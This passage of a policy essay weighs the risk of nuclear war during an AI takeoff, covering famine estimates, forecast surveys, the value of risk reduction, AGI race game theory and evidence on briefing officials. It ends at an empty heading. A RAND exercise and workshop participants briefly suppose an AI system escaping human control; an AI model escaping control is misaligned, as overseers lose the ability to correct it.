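How severe the famine is depends heavily on what survivors do. In the model, if countries stop trading food and people eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock, a larger war between India and Pakistan, producing 47 million tonnes of soot, leaves 2.5 billion people without food. But if people eat all of that grain, waste nothing and share food across the world, the same model shows enough food for everyone after that war. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether survivors could get a balanced diet from foods suited to such conditions, and treats 150 million tonnes of soot as only one possible outcome.

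At the request of the US Congress, a National Academies committee independently reviewed this research in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own, but found large uncertainties at every step, from how many weapons the two sides would use to how cities would burn and how societies would respond. It thought it more plausible that states would use about half of their arsenals than all of them, and its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the model above. It concluded that these uncertainties, together with gaps in data and models, rule out precise estimates for any particular war.

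*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. The published studies largely agree that enough soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. Ross thinks the laboratories' interest in a strong nuclear posture influences their judgement. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

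Neither the famine model nor the National Academies review covers radioactive fallout. Fallout from bombs that explode close to the ground can kill people nearby for days or weeks afterward. The toll would depend on the wind and on how many people found shelter. These deaths would add to the 360 million from the explosions.

The calculations below assume a billion deaths, a round number between the immediate toll and the toll from the worst famine. A war over AI could kill far fewer people, particularly if it stayed conventional.

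### How likely nuclear war is in an ordinary year

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest expert survey on this question. It covered 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, who estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster said 1 per cent. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 1 to 18.5 per cent. Spread over about 21 years, the two medians come to roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year.

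A war that killed a billion people would be less likely than one that killed 10 million. Williams and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants estimated the risk of a nuclear war killing at least a tenth of humanity. The estimates work out at about 0.12 per cent a year for the experts, of whom there were only 12, and 0.06 per cent for the 88 superforecasters. A 2005 survey implied a much higher yearly risk of 2.2 per cent, but it covered any nuclear attack, however small.

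Forecasters in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35 per cent, which they thought was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. The 0.5 per cent baseline used below for illustration is therefore somewhat high for a war that kills a billion people.

History is little help in choosing between these figures. In The Latecomer's *Decreasing the Risk of Nuclear War Is Hard, but Possible*, Gentzel and Southey point out that people could not tell a yearly risk of 2 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. If each year's risk were independent, the chance of surviving the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test would have been about 20 per cent at the higher risk and 93 per cent at the lower. The absence of nuclear war in that time is evidence for the lower figure, but not enough to rule out the higher one.

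Even skilled forecasters can disagree enormously about nuclear risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon exploding over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

### Why uncertainty about AI raises the average

Cotton-Barratt's asymmetry also raises the average risk, because a tenfold rise adds more than a tenfold fall removes. If a baseline of 0.5 per cent a year is equally likely to become 5 per cent or 0.05 per cent, the average is about 2.5 per cent. Someone with no idea whether AI will make war more or less likely should therefore still expect more risk on average.

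The tenfold rise doesn't even have to be as likely as the fall. If it has probability p and the fall has probability 1 − p, the average risk is the baseline multiplied by

10p + (1 − p)/10.

This is greater than 1 whenever p is above one eleventh, so someone who thought the fall was nine times as likely as the rise would still expect the average to go up slightly.

The argument depends on the possible changes being large. If the risk were equally likely to double or halve, the average would rise by only a quarter. The argument also assumes that AI is as likely to multiply the risk by a given factor as to divide it by that factor. If AI were instead equally likely to add or subtract 0.4 percentage points, the average would stay at 0.5 per cent. Ratios are a natural way to think about small probabilities, but AI's effects need not be symmetrical in that way.

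There is also some evidence, so the estimate should not assume complete ignorance. The reasons for expecting nuclear deterrence to survive a short AI lead suggest that the risk will most likely change little or not at all. With a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold rise, a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold fall and an 80 per cent chance of no change, the average risk is about 0.9 per cent a year, which is nearly double the baseline but far below 2.5 per cent.

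Using the expert surveys as the baseline may count AI's effects twice, because forecasts that run to 2045 could already include them. Some participants in Williams and colleagues' study mentioned new military technologies. But the median participant would not have changed their forecast if they had learned that missile submarines would become more detectable by 2030, so many participants may not have considered the changes a takeoff could bring.

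### What a small reduction would be worth

Suppose the dangerous period lasts five years. At 5 per cent a year, the chance of war is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6 per cent. At 0.05 per cent a year, it is 0.25 per cent. The average of these is 11.4 per cent. Work that cut this chance by one hundredth would lower it by 0.114 percentage points. With a billion lives at stake, that would save about 1.1 million lives in expectation. Most likely the work would save nobody, because either there would have been no war anyway or the war would happen regardless.

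The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of war in the period | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 1,140,000 |
| AI leaves the risk at 0.5% a year | 2.5% | 250,000 |
| The risk doubles or halves | 3.1% | 310,000 |
| The risk has an 80% chance of not changing, and a 10% chance each of rising or falling tenfold | 4.3% | 430,000 |
| The baseline is 0.12% a year | 3.0% | 300,000 |
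| The period lasts ten years | 20.3% | 2,030,000 |
| The war kills 360 million people | 11.4% | 410,000 |
| The war kills 5 billion people | 11.4% | 5,700,000 |
| The work cuts the risk by one ten-thousandth | 11.4% | 11,000 |

Combining several cautious assumptions lowers the total further. A baseline of 0.12 per cent, with an 80 per cent chance that AI changes nothing, gives about 110,000 lives. That is still a great many, but it depends on the assumed cut of one hundredth, which no evidence yet supports.

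Almost all of the expected benefit comes from the case in which AI makes war more likely. Cutting the risk by one hundredth only in that case would save about 1.13 million lives, compared with about 12,500 for the same cut only in the case where AI makes the world calmer. Anyone planning briefings or commitments should therefore ask whether these would still work in a severe crisis, when the governments might no longer trust each other.

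The probability and the death toll have to describe the same kind of war. Multiplying the chance of any nuclear attack by the deaths from the worst one would overstate the expected deaths. The death toll can also affect the probability, because leaders may be less willing to start a war that they expect to be worse. Many of the scientists Ross describes think that nuclear winter makes a first strike self-defeating, since the attacker would starve too.

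### Whether the work would change the odds

Even if a nuclear war could kill a billion people, the value of work to prevent one depends on how much that work can reduce the risk. Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters how much particular policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe. The median expert thought that a secure network allowing the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to talk in a crisis would cut it by 25 per cent, while superforecasters expected 15 per cent. For fail-safe reviews, in which each state looks for ways that it might use its weapons by mistake, the figures were 20 and 10 per cent. Experts thought that six policies together would halve the risk, and superforecasters expected a slightly smaller reduction.

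Governments would have to adopt these policies first. The median expert gave the crisis network a 15 per cent chance of adoption, rising to 25 per cent if a nonprofit had $500 million to promote it. Multiplying those ten extra percentage points by a 25 per cent cut in risk gives a 2.5 per cent reduction in the total risk. The superforecasters' figures, eight extra points and a 15 per cent cut, give a 1.2 per cent reduction.

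Cutting the risk by one hundredth is therefore an ambitious target. If the effect is proportional to spending, it would cost about $200 million by the experts' figures and about $400 million by the superforecasters'. That would be a few hundred dollars per life if it saved 1.1 million lives, or roughly $2,000 to $4,000 per life with the more cautious total of 110,000. These would be excellent results, but they come from multiplying medians, so they may not match what any participant believed.

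These forecasts also concern a crisis network, not education about AI or a commitment to share its power. The closest of the six policies to either was an assessment of the risks from AI, which experts thought would cut the risk by 20 per cent and superforecasters by 7 per cent. In a separate part of the survey, the median expert thought regular high-level dialogue between the United States and China would cut it by 25 per cent and had a 45 per cent chance of happening, but only ten experts answered those questions. In the wider study, the median participant thought summits between adversaries would make no difference. The value of briefings depends on whether teaching changes decisions, which these forecasts don't measure.

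Outside groups sometimes appear to influence nuclear policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, says in its *2025 Impact Report* (2026) that it convinced the US government to carry out a fail-safe review between 2022 and 2024. It has since held workshops with Indian, Pakistani and Chinese experts. NTI also sees its progress reflected in a Chinese government document from November 2025, which includes language on preventing unauthorised or accidental launches. This is NTI's account of its own success, though. Officials might have ordered the American review anyway, and it is unclear how much the review reduced the risk.

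A policy can also fail because leaders react to it. Gentzel and Southey call this risk compensation. Their example is American football, where helmets may have led to more deaths because coaches began training players to hit with their heads. Similarly, states that feel safe from nuclear war may take greater risks in smaller conflicts. Eight per cent of the experts in Williams and colleagues' study thought that ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would increase the danger of catastrophe, partly by weakening deterrence. Because the stakes are high, such mistakes could do great harm. A badly designed programme that raised the risk by one hundredth would cause 1.1 million more deaths in expectation.

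### Whether other people are already doing it

Extra work is worth less if others would have done it anyway. Governments have the strongest reasons to avoid nuclear war and spend far more on nuclear risk than charities do, though much of their money goes to preventing terrorism and the spread of weapons. As a very rough guess, governments do about $1 billion worth of relevant work a year. That would pay for 20,000 workers at $50,000 each, but this number depends on the guess, and there seems to be no reliable count of the field's staff.

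Charitable funding is much smaller. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that it fell from around $50 million a year to around $35 million as the MacArthur Foundation, the largest donor, withdrew. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that, according to grantees, the nuclear field was suffering more than the other fields the foundation was leaving, partly because it had few other funders.

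The largest remaining charitable funder of work to reduce nuclear risk has given more than $160 million over four decades, or about $4 million a year, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). The $500 million in the survey equals about 14 years of all charitable spending on this work at the current rate, so a nonprofit probably couldn't spend it well without first training many more people.

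There are more proposals than the available money can fund. One group of funders received nearly 500 applications and chose 12, worth $5.44 million in total (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026), though the rejected projects were not necessarily good. The fall in charitable funding has hardly changed the total effort, because governments spend so much more.

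There is stronger evidence that preparing for an AI takeoff in particular is neglected. The $3.2 million went to seven projects on how AI and other new technologies affect nuclear risk, covering subjects such as the safe use of AI in nuclear operations and the vulnerability of mobile launchers. The published descriptions of these projects and the 12 others don't mention automated research or a plan for sharing AI's power. Officials who doubt that a takeoff will happen have little reason to fill this gap. But research institutes such as RAND and CNAS already study conflict over advanced AI, and governments may be doing so in secret, so the grant lists alone cannot show how neglected the subject is.

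### Whether a nuclear war could do good by stopping dangerous AI

Cotton-Barratt thinks it possible but unlikely that a nuclear war would prevent something worse by stopping AI development. People who expect advanced AI to kill everyone might believe this, and conclude that preventing a nuclear war is worth less than it seems. But a nuclear war would probably leave many survivors and most technical knowledge intact, so it would delay AI without ending it. The surviving powers would be more frightened and hostile, with more reason to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for caution or a pause.

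A war that destroyed the factories making advanced chips might set AI back by decades, which people could in principle use to make it safer. Cotton-Barratt's reply is a judgement about how survivors would behave, with no close precedent to support it. But the opposing argument depends on much more going right, because survivors would have to use the delay better than people would have used the years of peace.

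A nuclear war would also have to reduce the risk from AI by a very large amount to save more lives than it took. A war that killed a billion people would kill about an eighth of humanity, so counting only people alive today, it would have to lower the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 12 percentage points. If it killed 5 billion, the required reduction would be about 60 points. If we also count future generations, a smaller reduction would be enough, because preventing extinction would matter far more than the deaths in the war. But counting them also makes it more serious if the war raises the risk of extinction, which could happen if a second attempt at AI is hostile and hurried.

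## Teaching decision-makers: content, methods and evidence

Teaching can change what officials believe and sometimes what they do, but the best evidence comes from subjects much simpler than a war over AI. In an experiment in Brazil, for example, mayors who heard that a cheap policy worked became more likely to adopt it. No comparable evidence shows that briefings or exercises make a government less likely to attack a rival. The case for teaching leaders about an AI takeoff therefore rests partly on theory and on a few disputed examples from the Cold War.

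### Who has to learn, and what

Heads of government would make the final decision to attack or negotiate, but they usually choose from options that advisers and military commanders present. If the advisers have never considered a deal, the leader may never hear of one. Legislators matter too, because they fund weapons and can block treaties. Company heads know more than most officials about the newest AI systems, but may not realise how threatening those systems look to a rival government. The teaching also has to reach every side, because an American president who understood the danger could still face an attack from Chinese or Russian leaders who did not.

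All of these people need to know roughly how fast AI is advancing and how far weapons lag behind it, and how uncertain the first-mover advantage is. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns of an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. A leader who has heard why nuclear deterrence would probably survive a rival's short lead has less reason to panic about falling slightly behind.

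Leaders also need to know what their rivals believe. American officials, for example, might wrongly assume that Beijing shares their view of AGI. And leaders need to know which peaceful arrangements are available, because they are unlikely to invent a new kind of agreement during a crisis.

A briefing on only the most likely future would leave out the cases that matter most. According to Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those trends could take.

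Leaders will also hear from organisations with a stake in the policies they recommend. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues to policymakers that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's in AI. That may be right, but American AI companies such as Anthropic could benefit from policies based on it. Leaders who hear only this argument also won't learn what a rival might do when it falls behind.

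### Why each side must know what the other knows

Suppose American and Chinese leaders each privately conclude that racing to AGI is too dangerous. They may race anyway if neither knows the other has reached the same conclusion.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war. If only one accelerates, it is more likely to get AGI first, but the slower country still does so with probability x.

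For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 25 per cent. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 per cent. Being first is worth an extra 80, so the better chance is worth 20. If the shared cost is only 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both race even though both would prefer that neither did. If the shared cost is 30, a country's expected payoffs are:

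| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep to the baseline** | 60 | 10 |
| **Accelerate** | 50 | 30 |

Now each country does best by matching its rival, and both would prefer to stay at the baseline pace. With these numbers, a country should accelerate if it thinks the chance of its rival accelerating is above one third. In general, if G is the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the shared cost c is larger than G, the threshold is 1 − G/c. Raising c to 100 would raise the threshold to 80 per cent, so leaders who took the danger more seriously could stay at the baseline pace despite much more doubt about each other.

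Private understanding is not enough to remove that doubt. American leaders may know that the cost is 30 but think Chinese leaders believe it is 10. They will then expect China to accelerate, and will accelerate themselves. Even if the Americans learn that Chinese leaders also know the cost is 30, Chinese leaders who don't know the Americans have learned this may still expect them to race. Both sides need common knowledge, which means that each side knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows it knows them, and so on.

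In practice a few of these steps may be enough, but separate briefings in Washington and Beijing would not provide even those. A joint report or a meeting could, because each side would see the other receive the same evidence. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* proposes research and teaching to make the basic strategic situation common knowledge among decision-makers.

Common knowledge would not help if the shared cost really were 10, since it would only confirm that both sides would race. Even at 30, Abraham and colleagues think the countries would need ways to verify each other's behaviour. Their model also assumes that both countries already see the same risks and rewards, which teaching would have to bring about. Common knowledge also matters in a military crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike.

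### Ways of teaching

Written analysis costs little to produce, and rival governments can read it too. For example, in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn polarised arguments about AGI into concrete strategies. But busy leaders may never read such work. A briefing gives them a short version and a chance to ask questions, although few governments would trust a briefing from a rival.

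Crisis exercises make officials use what they have learned. Countries other than the United States can hold them, and civilians can take part. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held in 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The participants came from government, universities and business.

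Joint scientific reports are better suited to creating common knowledge. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to advise on the first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. Such reports can establish shared facts about AI, but governments are less likely to let their experts agree on who would win a war. Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states, can cover more sensitive subjects. Their effect depends on whether people in power listen to the participants afterward.

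Forecasts can show leaders exactly how much experts disagree, and forecasters can update them quickly. But no forecaster has a record of predicting AI takeoffs. AI-assisted analysis might keep up with events better than any human team. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests building tools to help leaders make sense of a changing world, early enough for people to adopt and trust them. These tools would create common knowledge only if both sides trusted them.

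| Method | Reach | Depth | Cost | Access to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written analysis | Wide | Depends on how closely people read it | Low | Good if public |
| Briefings | A few offices at a time | Moderate | Low | Poor |
| Crisis exercises | About a dozen people per session | High, but brief | Moderate, mostly staff and officials' time | Usually poor |
| Joint scientific reports | Wide | High on technical facts, low on strategy | High, and slow | Good |
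| Track II dialogue | A few dozen well-connected people | High if it lasts for years | Moderate | Good |
| Forecasting | Wide | Low without the reasoning behind the numbers | Low | Good if public |
| AI-assisted analysis | Potentially very wide | Unproven | Low once the tools exist | Poor unless both sides trust the tool |

The entries are rough judgements, but they suggest that teaching one's own government requires different methods (exercises and briefings) from creating common knowledge with a rival (joint reports and Track II dialogues).

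### Inside RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the format that RAND's Day After AGI exercises share. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the senior group that advises the US president on national security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

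An expert first briefs the players, who can ask questions. They then discuss what the crisis means, consider options from their imaginary staffs and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first answers. In some sessions, the players also consider what the government could have done beforehand. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from different sessions.

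*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario that RAND ran six times. The first turn opens with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a crash programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

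The players had to decide whether to believe either claim. They also argued about what was holding American companies back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The players wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

Players' views on whether there was a first-mover advantage influenced how much risk they would accept. Those who expected one favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. These views also affected how seriously players considered options that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable.

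Players' beliefs about safety also affected which strategy they preferred. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

These patterns suggest that teaching should concentrate on whether a first-mover advantage exists and how dangerous AGI would be. But RAND did not assign beliefs at random, so the beliefs may not have caused the recommendations. Some people's existing distrust of China, for example, might have both made them accept the first-mover argument and shaped their advice. Changing their minds about AGI would then do little to change that advice.

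In the Robot Insurgency scenario, players face a huge cyberattack without knowing who launched it. If China was responsible, they thought they might need to mobilise forces around Taiwan, but if an AI system had escaped human control, they would urgently need China's help. Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as incompatible. A written briefing could teach the same lesson, but the players learned it while trying to choose a response.

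RAND's exercises have reached many people, but not always those who would make the decisions. Girven reports 1,400 hours of play, equivalent to about 700 places in two-hour sessions, though some people may have played more than once. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten further exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials. But in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials; the other 33 were analysts. The players also all took the role of advisers to the American president. They may learn to think about China this way, but they do not find out what Chinese leaders think, and Chinese leaders do not see what the players have learned.

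### The workshops behind Converging Risks

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank, brought together a wider range of specialists. Its report *Converging Risks* (2026) draws on six roundtables held in 2025 and 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI and paid for the project. Separate sessions covered nuclear command, biological risks, cyberattacks, military uses of AI, and AGI. A final session looked at how these dangers interact. FAS also gave six briefings to policymakers and one to the press. More than 300 people attended its workshops.

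The participants disagreed about what AI would become. Some thought its promoters exaggerated its abilities, others saw it as a powerful but manageable technology, and others expected systems that might escape human control. Instead of trying to make them agree, FAS used its report to give policymakers questions to ask of any proposal, including what evidence would count against its assumptions and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course. This seems sensible for officials who have to act before experts agree.

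FAS's account of the project lists meetings and attendance but includes no measure of whether anyone's views changed. None of the listed contributors works at a Chinese or Russian institution, although the list includes only people who agreed to be named. The workshops may have helped American nuclear and AI experts understand one another, but they probably did little to create common knowledge between rival governments.

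### Experiments on informing officials and the public

The most useful experiment on whether information changes policy was about tax collection rather than war. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained the letters and described trials showing that they worked. Of the invited mayors, 37.9 per cent came.

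Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned officials without knowing which mayors had been invited. About 32 per cent of the towns in the comparison group were using reminders. Attending the session raised this share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly zero to 21 points. Most invited mayors did not attend, so the average effect of an invitation was about four points.

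The information seems to have spread within town halls. Tax officials in towns whose mayors attended had more accurate beliefs about the letters, even though the session was for mayors. This is encouraging for anyone who can reach only part of a government. However, Hjort and colleagues cannot rule out that a simple recommendation without research behind it would have worked just as well.

Reminder letters were also about as easy to adopt as a policy can be. They were cheap and uncontroversial, helped mayors get something they already wanted, and gave rivals nothing to exploit. Holding back in an AI race would require sacrifices and be politically dangerous, and nobody can run repeated trials of a takeoff to find out whether it works. A ten-point effect is therefore probably close to the most that a single session on AI could achieve, and the real effect might be nearly zero.

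In a separate experiment, the same researchers showed municipal officials the results of studies on early childhood programmes. On average, the officials moved their beliefs towards the findings, and they did not accept only the results they liked. They were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to see a study. But about a quarter did not change their beliefs at all. If four advisers responded independently at the same rate, the chance that all four would change their beliefs in response to a new finding would be only about one in three.

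Research on nuclear winter is closer to the subject of war, but it mostly concerns the public. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of each group spent a minute looking at graphics about nuclear winter. Everyone then read fictional news reports of Russia exploding three nuclear weapons in Ukraine and said how they wanted their government to respond.

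In Britain, 157 of the 750 people who had not seen the graphics supported a nuclear strike on Russia, compared with 135 of the 750 who had. In the United States, the numbers were 158 and 131. The *Opinion Poll Survey* from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that ran the study, describes these as falls of 13 and 16 per cent. Those are relative changes, and support fell by only about three or four percentage points. Ingram treats the results as statistically significant, but they pass the usual 5 per cent test only when the two countries are combined.

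Almost all of the American effect came from Democrats, whose party held the presidency. The number of Democrats who supported a nuclear strike fell from 96 to 66, while the number among other Americans went from 62 to 65. Differences between subgroups often arise by chance, but this one is a reason to test whether the effect of information about war depends on people's party. The people who saw the graphics had also just answered questions about how a nuclear war would kill people, which may have affected their views on a strike. Ingram measured those views immediately afterwards, so the effect might not last.

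Other survey experiments have had similar results. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, a summary of two of them by the campaign group World BEYOND War, reports that vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack made Americans less likely to support one. However, people were more willing to support an attack if the president had decided on it. Public education might therefore reduce support less in a real crisis than in a survey. It could still influence leaders indirectly, because British parliamentarians and American and British officials become more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear state when they hear that the public supports it.

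There is little strong evidence on how exercises affect players' views, and the historical examples are mixed. In September 1964, senior American officials played a war game called SIGMA II, which suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give up, but the United States began a sustained bombing campaign the following March. In 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger secretly took part in Proud Prophet, a game that ended in all-out nuclear war. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, the experience led officials to drop several reckless ideas about how to fight the Soviet Union. Proud Prophet may have had more effect because Weinberger saw his own plans fail, but two cases are too few to be sure.

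### Scientists and the 1972 ABM Treaty

The best-known example of experts teaching both sides concerns anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. By the early 1960s, some American scientists had concluded that these defensive weapons would make everyone less safe, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences, and a country with good defences might be more tempted to strike first.

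Two of these scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented the argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964 at a Pugwash conference, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Soviet leaders were not convinced. When Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same case to Premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack was immoral. Yet in 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two sites, with 100 interceptors per site.

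The political scientist Emanuel Adler later argued that a community of American experts had developed the idea of arms control and passed it on to Soviet experts and officials. The simplest rival explanation for the limits on missile defence is that the systems worked badly and cost too much. The Soviet Union had learned how hard missile defence was by building a system around Moscow. American politics also favoured limits. Many people did not want interceptors near their cities, and in 1969 the Senate split evenly over an attempt to block the American system.

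Soviet leaders could have wanted the treaty without accepting the scientists' theory. By 1972 they had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and they had good reason to avoid a new competition in which American technology might give the United States the lead.

Kosygin's reply suggests that a good argument was not enough. But cost and self-interest do not fully explain why the two governments chose to limit defences, which most people would have considered less threatening than offensive weapons. The scientists probably gave leaders a worked-out idea that became attractive once the leaders' interests changed. Analysts could do the same for AI by designing agreements before governments want them. Discouragingly, the treaty came eight years after Ruina and Gell-Mann's paper.

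### Nuclear winter in Reagan's and Gorbachev's thinking

Scientists first warned the public about nuclear winter in 1983, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held their first two summits in 1985 and 1986. Ingram says there is strong evidence that the research significantly influenced both men, but does not give any of that evidence.

There is some evidence that scientists' warnings about nuclear war reached leaders. In a newspaper interview in early 1985, Reagan cited such warnings and compared the effects of nuclear war to a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption that brought snow in summer. Gorbachev said in 2000 that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. Soviet scientists had also worked on the problem, so he did not have to rely on American claims.

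However, Reagan already disliked nuclear weapons. He announced his plan for a shield against them in March 1983, months before the main nuclear winter studies appeared, and his administration later used nuclear winter to argue for it. In October 1983 he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had left him greatly depressed. A war scare the following month may also have influenced him.

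Gorbachev needed to end an expensive arms race and repair a weak economy, and the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 showed him what radiation could do. He made his remark about nuclear winter well over a decade later, when he had reason to present his decisions as a response to science and conscience.

Nuclear winter research probably strengthened views that both leaders already held and gave them a respectable way to explain those views. It's much harder to show that the research changed what either of them did. The ABM case is stronger evidence of expert influence, because the scientists proposed a particular limit and the treaty later included it.

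Both cases are also famous because agreements followed. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded FAS in 1945, and many of them campaigned for international control of atomic energy. They had enormous prestige and understood the weapons better than anyone, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan.

### How to tell whether a programme works

To find out whether participants learned anything, organisers could ask them the same questions before a session, just after it and six months later. Counting reports, meetings or satisfied participants does not show this. The questions should include practical ones, such as what participants would advise if a rival announced a crash programme to build AGI. If their beliefs change but their advice does not, the sessions have probably taught the wrong thing.

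A programme that aims at common knowledge could ask American and Chinese participants for their views and then ask each group to guess the other's answers. More accurate guesses would be direct evidence of progress, even if the two groups still disagreed about AI.

Organisers could also copy the Brazilian experiment by choosing at random which officials to invite first and comparing them with those still waiting. Even if everyone invited attended, a study would need about 340 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Brazil. It would therefore work best with junior staff and military students, since only a few dozen people would advise the leaders of the great powers in a crisis.

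For those people, the evidence has to come from tracking their decisions. Before the teaching starts, the organisers should write down which decisions they hope to influence and what they expect to happen without the teaching. Afterwards, they can look for their ideas in speeches, plans and negotiating positions, and ask officials where the ideas came from. This is weaker than an experiment, and officials may be too polite to say that a briefing made no difference, but it is much better than claiming credit for any welcome decision that followed.

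### How teaching fails

A programme can easily attract the wrong audience. Younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to attend the session in Brazil, and people who volunteer for an AI exercise are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues are. The officials who most need to attend may be those who think the subject is a distraction. Organisers could try adding the material to meetings and courses that these officials already have to attend.

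Even well-chosen officials soon leave their posts. A new American president fills about 4,000 political posts, and military officers often change jobs every two or three years, so a programme that trains one administration may have to start again with the next. The mayors in Brazil were about to begin four-year terms, which gave them time to use what they learned. Teaching new officials early, along with the career staff who stay on, should make the benefits last longer. Printed summaries also help because people can pass them on.

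The hardest problem during a takeoff would be keeping the material up to date. RAND set the opening of its Robot Insurgency scenario in late 2025 or early 2026, a period that has already passed. If AI progress sped up tenfold, a three-month-old briefing would be as out of date as a briefing from two and a half years ago is today. CNAS recommends that the US government track the inputs to AGI and the key performance thresholds of the most advanced systems. This tracking would help teachers revise their material.

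Some lessons should last much longer because they do not depend on the latest AI model. These include why promises fail when power shifts and why each side needs to know what the other knows. Officials could learn these lessons well before a crisis and then need only a short update on the technology. But an update that exaggerated a rival's progress could make officials more likely to attack.

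## When informing leaders raises the risk

Even an accurate briefing could make a leader more likely to start a war. Burdette and Demelash found that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring fast, decisive and lasting advantages. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to this finding in October 2025 and saw a dilemma for people who work on AI policy. They can explain to policymakers how powerful AI may become, and risk creating that expectation, or they can mostly avoid the subject and hope that powerful AI makes the world more stable.

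Clark relays the RAND paper's proposal to disperse and harden data centres so that attacking them achieves less, and does not recommend silence. The dilemma is about what makes war more or less likely, and Burdette and Demelash still think war is unlikely. Nobody seems to have shown that a briefing ever made a government readier to attack. This would be hard to show because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, testing the theory requires measuring what leaders expected as well as how power actually shifted.

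### Why silence would probably fail

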